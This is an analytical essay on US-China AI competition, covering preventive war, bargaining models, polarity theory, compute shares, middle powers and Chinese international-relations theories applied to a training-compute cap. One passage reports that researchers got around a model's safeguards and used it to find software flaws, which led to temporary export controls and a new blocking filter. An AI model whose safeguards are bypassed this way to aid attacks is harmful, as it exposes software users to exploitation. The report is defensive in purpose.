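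The record with nuclear programmes also suggests that governments consider preventive attacks far more often than they carry them out. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action. The United States had overwhelming military superiority and a clear deadline, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller makes the related point about AGI that a motive is not enough, because leaders also have to decide that force would work at an acceptable risk. Defenders can influence that decision by protecting their facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering the rival something better than war. Threatening retaliation is the least reliable of these against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

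*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals by promising credibly not to "trample" them if it gained a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were confident that the advantage was coming and that Washington would want to abuse it. Its conclusions are more hopeful for the case it considers realistic, in which rivals are unsure.

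The model gives a similar result. Suppose w is 0.9 and Washington promises China 0.5 in every later round, while China expects 0.2 if Washington breaks its word. China has to be about 81 per cent confident in the promise to prefer peace. If China also sees only an even chance that the American lead will weaken it, 63 per cent confidence is enough. The numbers are invented, but in this example a promise can prevent a war without being fully believable.

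### What if being first matters less than spreading the technology?

In all of these arguments, a lead in building AI turns into a lead in power. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every part of an economy. He argues that the country that spreads these technologies widely benefits most from them, and that this is often not the country with the most impressive inventions.

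In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemicals and excelled at scientific research. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many American industries. The country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use these tools and methods. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips would make it the leading economy. But the United States spread computers through its economy faster, and Japan never overtook it. Ding thinks similar judgments about China today exaggerate its strength, because China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

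If Ding is right, a lead of a year or two in the best models changes the balance of power slowly, over decades. In the bargaining model, the later probability of winning would be closer to 0.5 than to 0.3, so preventive war would be less attractive. The American lead would also do less to create order. Anthropic accepts part of this but ranks model quality first. It lists domestic adoption as a separate front and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely.

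Ding's cases are a limited guide to AI. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, but a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of that work itself. Military uses may also spread faster than economic ones. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability in weeks, while Fearon expects factories, training and many small decisions to cause delays. An author should therefore state how long a better model takes to make a country stronger, as well as how many months ahead the model is.

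### Does Washington supply its AI or withhold it?

Kindleberger thought the size of a country's lead mattered less than what the country did for others. An author who expects an American lead to bring order therefore has to say what the United States would provide. Anthropic's first scenario and the Trump administration's AI export policy both assume that other countries will get access to American AI. Events in June 2026 showed that this access can end quickly.

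On 12 June, less than a month after Anthropic published its scenarios, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

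Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a discovery by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went first to a group of American organisations that the government had approved. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI, too, was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

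This is weak evidence that the United States exploits its lead in the way Snidal described. The worry was apparently misuse, American customers lost access too, and Washington does not seem to have demanded anything from other governments in return. But companies and governments abroad learned that one letter could cut off a service the same evening, without a detailed explanation. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the work on approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Some middle powers may conclude that they need their own systems.

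Letting the world use the best American systems also helps rivals catch up, a problem Gilpin would have recognised. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy what American models can do. Keeping those systems at home would protect the lead but give other countries less reason to accept it. Sullivan and Feldman's answer in World Two is to give allies and partners secure access while preventing uncontrolled spread. The June order made no exception for allies, so an author who adopts this answer has to explain why the next order would.

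## Choosing how many powers the scenarios contain

A government that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could try to build its own system, pool resources with its neighbours or switch to Chinese models. Most of the American scenario sets leave little room for these responses, because the United States and China make nearly all the decisions. Political scientists call the number of great powers in a system its polarity. A system is unipolar with one, bipolar with two and multipolar with more. An author who writes about only two powers is making a claim about polarity. Scholars have disagreed about the effects of polarity for sixty years.

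### Are two powers safer than five?

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. In his example, the Cold War, each superpower knew which rival to watch and had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz thought that leaders facing several rivals at once are more likely to misjudge one of them. Waltz (2000) adds that states in a multipolar system depend on alliances for their security, which complicates the competition.

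In the same year, Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that when there are more than two camps, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, so hatreds are less likely to harden than when every quarrel is with the same enemy. They also thought that a state has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two can get into an arms race. If a state divides its attention equally among n − 1 other powers, each gets 1/(n − 1) of it, which is 100 per cent with two powers in total and 25 per cent with five. If an arms race needed 30 per cent, five powers that divided their attention this way would never start one. But states seldom divide their attention equally, and even in a world of five powers Washington would presumably watch China far more closely than India.

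Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, suggests that both sides could be right, because "bipolar" can mean either that two states hold most of the power or that alliances divide the great powers into two blocs. Wayman measured the two separately for the major powers from 1815 to 1965 and found almost no correlation between them.

To measure how power was distributed, he checked whether the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. Three-quarters of the wars that broke out when they did were small, whereas three-quarters of those that broke out in the other, multipolar years were large, including both world wars. But wars were no more frequent in the multipolar years, which made up 34 per cent of the period and had 27 per cent of the wars. These results support Waltz on the size of wars. The results for alliances support Deutsch and Singer, but only in the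 twentieth century, when more war followed as alliances hardened into two blocs. The relationship was reversed in the nineteenth century.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose work Wayman discusses, found more war in the twentieth century when there were more pairs of blocs. The two disagree partly because Wayman counted only major powers, while Bueno de Mesquita counted blocs among all states, so a grouping of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 affected his measure as much as NATO did. Wayman calls his analysis preliminary, and there have been too few great-power wars to settle the matter. An author can't use these statistics to show whether a two-power future for AI would be safe or dangerous.

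Wayman's explanation of why wars stay small is more useful. A self-sufficient superpower can abandon a reckless ally, whereas Germany in 1914 felt it could not abandon Austria-Hungary. The United States is not self-sufficient in AI, because it relies on chips made in Taiwan. An author who expects two AI powers to be as stable as the Cold War superpowers therefore has to explain what would happen if one of them were about to lose a supplier it could not replace.

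### The figures behind the two-power frame

The best evidence for the two-power frame is the count of leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The list grows as researchers add older models, and a later count by South Korea's science ministry gives the United States 59, China 35 and South Korea 8.

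The best American and Chinese models were close in quality in March 2026, when the top American model led by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Several stronger American models have come out since. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September President Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Trump's figure is in time, while the report's is in scores, and a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

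Computing power is much less evenly divided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. By Wayman's test, AI computing is bipolar, since the top two countries have far more than half. But the United States alone has more than half, so computing power supports a scenario with one power better than a scenario with two.

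These estimates leave about 18 per cent for everyone else, which is more than China has, but it is spread over many countries and American companies probably own some of it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and the remaining countries outside the United States 11 per cent. If the forecast is right, no third country will come close to China in the next five years.

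In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". He thinks that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence over AI but far less than the top two, may never catch up if progress keeps requiring enormous sums and AI starts to speed up its own development. Planned spending supports his view. The European Union hopes to put about 30 billion euros of public and private money into AI "gigafactories", while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, much of it for AI.

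### Building, blocking and setting rules

All these figures are about who can build frontier systems. A country also has power over AI if it can stop others from building them or set rules that builders have to follow, but scenario authors often count only the ability to build.

| Country or group | Can it build frontier systems? | Can it block others? | Can it set rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through chip designs and export controls | Yes, for its own companies and many buyers |
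| China | Close to the frontier | Partly, through rare earth minerals | Yes, at home |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | No, though South Korea is the nearest | Yes, while buyers have no substitute | Little on their own |
| European Union | No | Yes, through members such as the Netherlands | Yes, for companies that sell there |
| Gulf states | No | A little, by withholding money and energy | Little |
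| India | No | Little | Potentially, as a large market |

The power to block comes from the supply chain for chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It needs lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch company ASML, and the finished processors need fast memory, much of it from South Korea. Japan supplies materials and equipment. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies.

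Using this power would be risky. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could also retaliate by restricting processors or cloud services, or by pressuring countries it protects. Stopping deliveries would not switch off chips already in use, so a supplier's threat works better against planned data centres than existing ones.

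Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to cut a country off from AI. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models are close to the frontier and very cheap to obtain. A country without its own AI laboratory can keep using a model it has downloaded whatever Washington or Beijing decides, although it still needs chips to run the model and may not get the next version.

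The European Union is the clearest case of a power that sets rules for AI without building frontier systems. Large American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to its market. Brookings nonetheless calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management", since a company that can do without European customers could ignore the rules or withhold its best models. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration covering AI in November 2025 without the United States. Unlike EU rules, the declaration placed no obligations on American laboratories.

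Gulf money mainly buys access to foreign AI. According to the British think tank Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up on full technological independence and used its capital and energy to bargain for American models and data centres. This strengthens the United States as a builder, but it also lets the Emirates threaten to withdraw that capital and energy.

Several writers have proposed that middle powers pool their resources. Taylor and Tan (2025), in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, take as their model Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), recommends an EU-led group that could include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea and would share the cost of frontier development. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards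 trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. Brookings suggests sharing the most expensive parts of development, such as large training runs, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results.

The main objection is that this would not be enough. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that a country that wants to be sovereign in AI has to compete at the frontier, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". Brookings estimates that even its narrower plan for industrial AI and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars, but the most plausible sources could provide only tens of billions. I find Leicht convincing about countries that want to build AI. But Taiwan and the Netherlands already have blocking power without a frontier laboratory, so a scenario that leaves them out as builders may still need to include them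 as suppliers.

### The arithmetic of adding powers

A scenario with n powers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of powers. If each pair needed its own channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one Washington and Beijing are setting up, two powers would need one channel and five would need ten.

Agreements also look harder to reach with more members. Suppose each power joins with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two powers would both join in 0.8² = 64 per cent of cases, and five would all join in 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. On this reasoning, going from two powers to five roughly halves the chance of a complete agreement.

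Governments watch each other before they decide whether to join an agreement. Suppose a scenario has five powers, and the United States joins with probability 0.8. If it does, each of the other four joins with probability 0.95, because a country outside the agreement would lose access to American chips. If the United States stays out, each of the others joins with probability only 0.2. Each of the four is therefore 80 per cent likely to join overall, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. All five join in 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65 per cent, of cases, slightly more than the 64 per cent for two powers that each join with probability 0.8 and decide independently.

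A large member's entry can also make others less likely to join. Suppose the United States is 80 per cent likely to join, and each of the other four is certain to join without it but only 75 per cent likely to join with it. Each country is again 80 per cent likely to join overall, but all five join in only 0.8 × 0.75⁴, or about 25 per cent, of cases. The others might stay out because they hoped to benefit without complying, or because they saw the agreement as an American club. For instance, when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, China's foreign ministry said that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

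An agreement may not need all five. A limit on the supply of advanced chips might need only Taiwan and the Netherlands. If each joined with probability 0.8, the chance of an agreement would be 64 per cent, however many other countries stayed out. This assumes that the two decide independently, which is doubtful here too because Taiwan relies on American protection.

Blocking takes even fewer countries. Suppose three suppliers each make something that nobody else can, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of withholding it. The chance that at least one withholds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If their products were interchangeable, buyers would be cut off only if all three withheld at once, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. An author therefore needs to know whether buyers could replace a supplier before deciding whether to include it in the scenario.

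### Futures that a two-power axis cannot show

A coordination axis that runs from "the United States and China race" to "the United States and China cooperate" has no place for several futures that a planner might care about:

- Middle powers reach an agreement without Washington or Beijing. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing before release and proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. On a two-power axis, even a binding version would look like no coordination at all.
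- The United States and China impose an arrangement on everyone else. If they enforced MIRI's draft treaty on states that had no say in it, a two-power axis would show full cooperation, while India might see two rivals protecting their position.
- A supplier uses its veto. The research group Forethought proposes that allies demand "chips for frontier access", and keep a credible option of selling to China if Washington refuses. A two-power axis could show the resulting change in the American lead, but not the Dutch or Korean decision that caused it.
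- Countries join overlapping groups. Kazakhstan signed the September call, joined China's new AI cooperation organisation and also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the American-led declaration of November.

The overlapping groups are the kind of cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer thought would reduce hostility, but they may not last. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, reported by Reuters in August, saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. If it did, and countries had to choose, alliances would move towards the two hostile blocs that Wayman associates with more war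 in the twentieth century.

More independent powers could make the world safer or more dangerous. Forethought thinks they could prevent one country's political failure from becoming a global one, and could put pressure on the United States and China to slow down. But it also lists a higher risk of war, stronger pressure to race and more difficulty controlling biological weapons. A set of scenarios that includes middle powers should allow for both kinds of result.

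### When two powers are enough

A set of scenarios that included every relevant country would be too large to use. Adding countries multiplies the number of scenarios, just as splitting China into several institutions does. If five powers can each join an agreement or refuse, there are already 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

An author can limit the number of combinations by adding roles instead of countries. The United States, China and "the chip suppliers" give eight combinations, some of which will lead to the same policy. Treating the suppliers as one actor is reasonable if they would probably act together. If one of them could stop production alone, the author needs a scenario in which it does so while the others keep selling.

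For each country left out, the author should write down the most important thing it could do during the period the scenarios cover, and check whether that would change an ending or a policy. If none of these actions would, two powers are enough. Two are usually enough for scenarios about a nuclear crisis between the United States and China, or about how their incident channel should work. They may also be enough for a longer contest if every other country would follow one of the two.

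The period the scenarios cover matters because some forms of power take longer to acquire than others. A set that ends in 2028 can probably leave out European frontier models, since Europe would have to find the money, build the data centres and train the models in two years. It must still include Taiwan, because Taiwan's chip factories could stop production at any time. The client matters too. A Dutch ministry needs the Netherlands in its scenarios even if American planners don't, because it has to decide how to use the power the country already has.

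## Modelling China's choices with Western and with Chinese theories

An author who limits a scenario to two powers still has to decide what China wants. Many English-language scenarios either give China's leaders American motives, so that Beijing pursues superintelligence for the reasons a US official would give, or portray them as caring only about control at home and domination abroad. Comparisons with the Soviet Union encourage the second portrayal. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the arguments for such comparisons and finds numerous ways to challenge them.

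Chinese scholars have their own theories of how states behave, three of which are well known outside China. They suggest motives that an author trained on Waltz and Keohane might miss. But an author who assumes that they describe how all Chinese people, or China's leaders, think can still produce a caricature, though a more learned one.

### Yan Xuetong: leadership decides who rises

Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants to explain how a rising state can displace a dominant one that is still ahead in wealth, technology, education and military strength. In his theory, moral realism, he attributes this to political leadership. Like other realists, he thinks a state's strength determines its interests, but he thinks the type of leadership determines its strategy for pursuing them.

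In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, Yan defines leadership by a government's ability to meet its responsibilities at home and keep its strategic credibility abroad. According to a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review, moral actions give a rising power credibility, which brings it authority and more power. "Moral" here has a lot to do with keeping promises. Yan's best type of international leadership is humane authority, which keeps its promises and holds everyone to the same standards, whereas a hegemon keeps its promises to allies but applies double standards.

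Yan also sorts national leaders into inactive, conservative, proactive and aggressive types. Roughly, a conservative leader relies on trade to gain influence, a proactive one seeks allies, and an aggressive one uses force. The scheme's weakness is that an analyst can easily call a government's leadership strong just because the country rose. A scenario author should therefore state the type of leadership before deciding how the story ends.

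*Bipolar rivalry in the early digital age* (Yan, 2020) dates the present rivalry between the United States and China from 2019 and argues that digital competition has replaced ideology as its main driver. Yan expects an "uneasy peace". An essay in China-US Focus, an online magazine, uses the same phrase and explains that nuclear deterrence prevents a conventional war while competition continues in cyberspace. In a 2021 essay that MEMRI, a media research institute, published in English (MEMRI, 2021), Yan expected China to challenge American dominance only where it has or can gain an advantage, which makes China more selective than it is in most race scenarios.

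### Qin Yaqing: relationships before calculation

Most Western theories start with a state that has preferences and then explain how it deals with other states. Qin (2016), in *A Relational Theory of World Politics*, traces this starting point to the Western idea of individual rationality. He starts with relationships instead. In his theory, states are "actors-in-relations", and a government decides what to do by first considering its relationships with the particular states involved. His 2018 book of the same title describes Chinese society as a nexus of relations in this sense.

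Qin doesn't deny that states calculate. Suppose a deal directly leaves China 2 units worse off but improves its standing with other countries by 3. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include both numbers and recommend the deal, so relational theory would add nothing if its only point were that friendships count. Qin makes the stronger claim that the relationship determines which losses a government counts in the first place. A government treats an offer as a favour to return when it comes from a friend and as a possible trap when it comes from an enemy. Wendt says something similar about enemies and friends, but Qin puts more weight on the whole web of relationships, including those with countries that are not party to the deal.

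In *Relationalism(s) unpacked*, Guzzini (2024) separates four uses of Qin's relationalism: as a view of what the world consists of, as an explanation of how politicians act, as a way for outsiders to interpret Chinese policy, and as a strategy with Confucian-inspired maxims. A scenario author needs the explanation of how politicians act, because a maxim about how leaders ought to treat other countries is poor evidence of how they will treat them.

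Qin's book applies the theory to power, cooperation and governance in general. An author who applies it to AI has to supply the link.

### Zhao Tingyang: an order with no outside

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes tianxia, literally "all under heaven", as a good world order. He set out the idea in a 2005 book in Chinese and later in *All under Heaven* (English edition 2021). The word refers to the whole earth, to the hearts of its people and to a political institution for the world. Zhao takes his model from the Zhou dynasty, which began about three thousand years ago, when a small people defeated the much larger Shang and had to find a way to govern many others without ruling them all directly.

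Zhao objects that existing international institutions are bargains between states, so nobody in them represents the world as a whole. A tianxia system would include everyone, and its politics would aim to turn enemies into friends. He also proposes a stricter test for agreements than the one economists usually apply, the Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. His "Confucian improvement" requires each side to gain whenever the other does. A limit on AI that benefited the United States and left China no better or worse off would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one.

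William Callahan replied in "Chinese Visions of World Order" (2008) that tianxia would be a new hegemony, an updated version of imperial China's hierarchy. If nobody is allowed to stay outside, people who do not want to join have no legitimate place, and turning them into friends may mean converting them. Zhao defends tianxia by saying that the system would belong to the world rather than to China and that countries would join willingly. This leaves open who would decide the world's interest when countries disagree. The Zhou precedent doesn't support his defence, because the Zhou king came to power by conquest and stood at the top of the system.

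Zhao's essays on AI are mainly about whether machines could become self-aware and what that would mean for humanity. His political theory is little help in predicting what Beijing will do next year. It is more useful for defining the cooperative end of a coordination axis, since a world institution that is more than a bargain between states would involve deeper cooperation than the institutionalist's treaty with inspections.

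### What the Chinese government has said and built

None of these theories is government policy. Yan has argued for years that China should form alliances, although non-alignment is official doctrine. Xi's talk of a shared future for humanity slightly resembles Zhao's ideas, but the resemblance doesn't show that the government has adopted Zhao's philosophy.

China's official position on AI goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It supports testing AI systems according to their risk and discussing a governance institution within the United Nations, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan, which added proposals on computing infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

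Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. The next day, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and objected to stretching the idea of national security to cover AI (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026, in Greek).

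China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). According to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Russia accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists WAICO's functions as sharing technology and experience, coordinating national strategies, and running joint research and education projects, and the list does not include inspection.

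Members have begun to say what they want from WAICO. At a first meeting in Beijing, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and models, criticised technological restrictions, and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China may struggle to supply all the computing power its partners want, because it is short of advanced chips itself.

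Beijing gave two rather different answers to the American calls in September 2026 to slow AI. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards against AI getting out of control, with the UN as the main channel (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

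Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* points out that Amodei's proposal called for strict chip controls and a strong American lead over China as well as restraint. Beijing's first answer addressed both parts at once, so it does not show that Beijing rejects all restraint. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American hegemony. In the same week, China's internet regulator issued a new safety framework that stresses the need to watch whether AI is advancing beyond human control. In Vesti.bg's assessment, Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but is not yet willing to accept outside limits on its development.

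### One proposal, four answers

Suppose somebody proposes capping training runs at 50 units of computing power, with foreign inspectors in data centres. The largest American run so far used 100 units and the largest Chinese run used 20. How would China respond?

An offensive realist would judge the cap by how it changes the gap between the two countries. On new runs it favours China, narrowing the gap from 80 units to 30 at once and closing it when China reaches 50. But if the United States keeps the models it has already trained with 100 units, the cap makes the American lead permanent, because China can never legally match them. An offensive realist would then expect China to refuse, or to sign and cheat. If both countries had to retire models above the cap, China might accept for as long as the treaty helped it catch up. It would still dislike inspectors, because a weaker state gains from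 keeping its rival unsure of how weak it is.

Institutionalists would ask whether inspections let each country detect the other's cheating. If inspectors visit only Chinese data centres, China learns nothing about American cheating and has no reason to sign. If joint teams inspect both countries, catch most violations and don't reveal too many secrets, China can accept the agreement even though it stays somewhat behind, provided its sensitivity to relative gains (k in Grieco's formula) is low.

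Under moral realism, the answer depends on the leaders. Aggressive leaders would refuse or cheat, and conservative ones would probably delay while the economy grew. Proactive leaders would sign if doing so won them support abroad, and would then be reluctant to cheat even if inspections were poor. In the earlier model of a repeated treaty, the weight on the future, w, had to be at least 0.71 if inspectors caught one cheat in five. If getting caught costs China 3 units of foreign support in every later round, on top of the 2 it loses when restraint ends, the condition becomes

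w ≥ 1/(1 + q(2 + 3)) = 1/(1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.5.

Without the lost support, inspectors would have to catch half of all cheats to have the same effect. Keohane also thinks reputation matters, so the two theories are close here, but Yan expects some leaders to care about credibility much more than others.

A relational theorist would expect China to care as much about who proposes an agreement as about its terms. If Washington proposed a cap while tightening chip controls, China would see it as another hostile act. If Indonesia and Kazakhstan proposed the same cap through the UN, refusing would damage relationships that China has spent years building. The theorist would also expect China to prefer starting with something mild, such as joint safety tests, and to admit inspectors once the two sides had worked together for a while.

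The table gives a likely answer to four versions of the proposal. The moral realist column assumes proactive leaders.

| Version | Offensive realism | Institutionalism | Moral realism | Relational theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington proposes it, and Americans inspect only Chinese sites | No | No | No | No |
| Washington proposes it, and joint teams inspect both countries reliably | No, because the American lead becomes permanent | Yes, if inspections protect secrets | Perhaps, if others would give China credit | Not while Washington treats China as a threat |
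| Indonesia and Kazakhstan propose it, with the same joint teams | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Probably |
| Washington proposes it, with joint teams, and both countries retire models above the cap | Perhaps, while China is catching up | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Not without better relations first |

All four theories predict that China would refuse the first version. Amodei's proposal was closest to that version, so the foreign ministry's answer in September is weak evidence for choosing between the theories. An author who wants the choice of theory to affect the outcome should include the second and third versions, which differ only in who makes the proposal.

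A follower of any of the theories could dispute these derivations. An offensive realist might say that China would accept the third version to embarrass Washington, confident that the United States would refuse. That is quite possible, given that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). An author should therefore record both whether China signs and what it does afterwards.

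### What Chinese strategists wrote, and what China signed

*Cultural Realism* (1995) provides the strongest evidence for the offensive realist's column, although its author, Alastair Iain Johnston, disagrees with realists about causes. Johnston read the Seven Military Classics, the main ancient Chinese texts on strategy, and memoranda that officials of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) wrote about the Mongols. He found two sets of ideas. In the first, which he linked to Confucius and Mencius, virtue and accommodation are preferable to force. Officials used this set largely to justify policies. In the second, a form of hard realpolitik, conflict is constant, force is effective, and a state should attack when it is strong enough. Johnston found that decisions followed the second set, and that the Ming were more aggressive when they were relatively strong.

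Johnston's account is a serious problem for anyone who infers restraint from official talk of harmony. But he thought Chinese strategists had learned realpolitik from their culture, and people can stop passing on what they have learned. Critics also object that the manuals of war he studied would naturally recommend fighting. Huiyun Feng, who studied the beliefs of Chinese leaders since 1949, found them more defensive than Johnston's account suggests. Ming memoranda are also weak evidence of how China would decide about data centres in 2030.

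Johnston's later book, *Social States* (2008), includes a case much closer to the cap. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions and provides for foreign inspectors. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the treaty would preserve a large American advantage in test data. Johnston argues that material interests alone do not explain the signature well, and that China signed partly out of concern for its image, especially among developing countries, a motive Yan and Qin would both recognise.

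Realists can reasonably reply that China finished a last series of tests weeks before it signed, and that it insisted on making inspections harder to start, so that they need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which has never entered into force. I still put more weight on this case than on the Ming dynasty, because it shows that a Chinese government can accept a limit that favours the United States while bargaining hard over inspections.

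### The charge of essentialism

Critics of a "Chinese school" say that it essentialises China by treating a huge and divided country as having one timeless way of thinking. Qin is the most open to this criticism, because he argues that a community's culture shapes the core of its theories. Qin and Nordin, in *Relationality and rationality in Confucian and Western traditions of thought*, make a similar argument about background knowledge. They respond that mainstream Western theory also came from a particular culture and looks universal only because it became dominant.

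That is a fair point about where theories come from, but it doesn't tell us which theory a Chinese official uses. Chinese scholars themselves disagree. Yan opposes the idea of a Chinese school, according to a Russian assessment that MEMRI published, and developed moral realism within the realist tradition. Yan sees a bipolar rivalry, while Wang Jisi of Peking University sees "two superpowers and many strong powers" (South China Morning Post's *Beyond bipolar*). Ziyuan Wang of China Foreign Affairs University uses Jervis's security dilemma to explain the digital rivalry in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (2025).

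Applying the Chinese theories to the United States too helps guard against caricature. Moral realism implies that the June order cutting off Fable 5 without warning reduced Washington's credibility with its allies, and so its power. Relational theory implies that Washington would take a cap more seriously from Britain than from Russia. Both claims are plausible. A scenario becomes a caricature again if it uses relationships and reputation to explain only China's choices, and cold calculation to explain America's.

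### Is China racing to the frontier?

How much China would lose under a cap depends on what it wants from AI. Sullivan and Feldman make China's aims one of their three axes, and the evidence about them is mixed.

Government plans mostly emphasise adoption. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets without having the world's best model. Pricing also suggests an emphasis on adoption. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Pro model, about a fifth of the $20 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Chen Jing, of a Beijing research institute, told the newspaper that the United States is ahead in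 chips, foundation models and capital, while China has a large market, a strong industrial system and many applications. Global Times is state media, but its price figures are easy to check.

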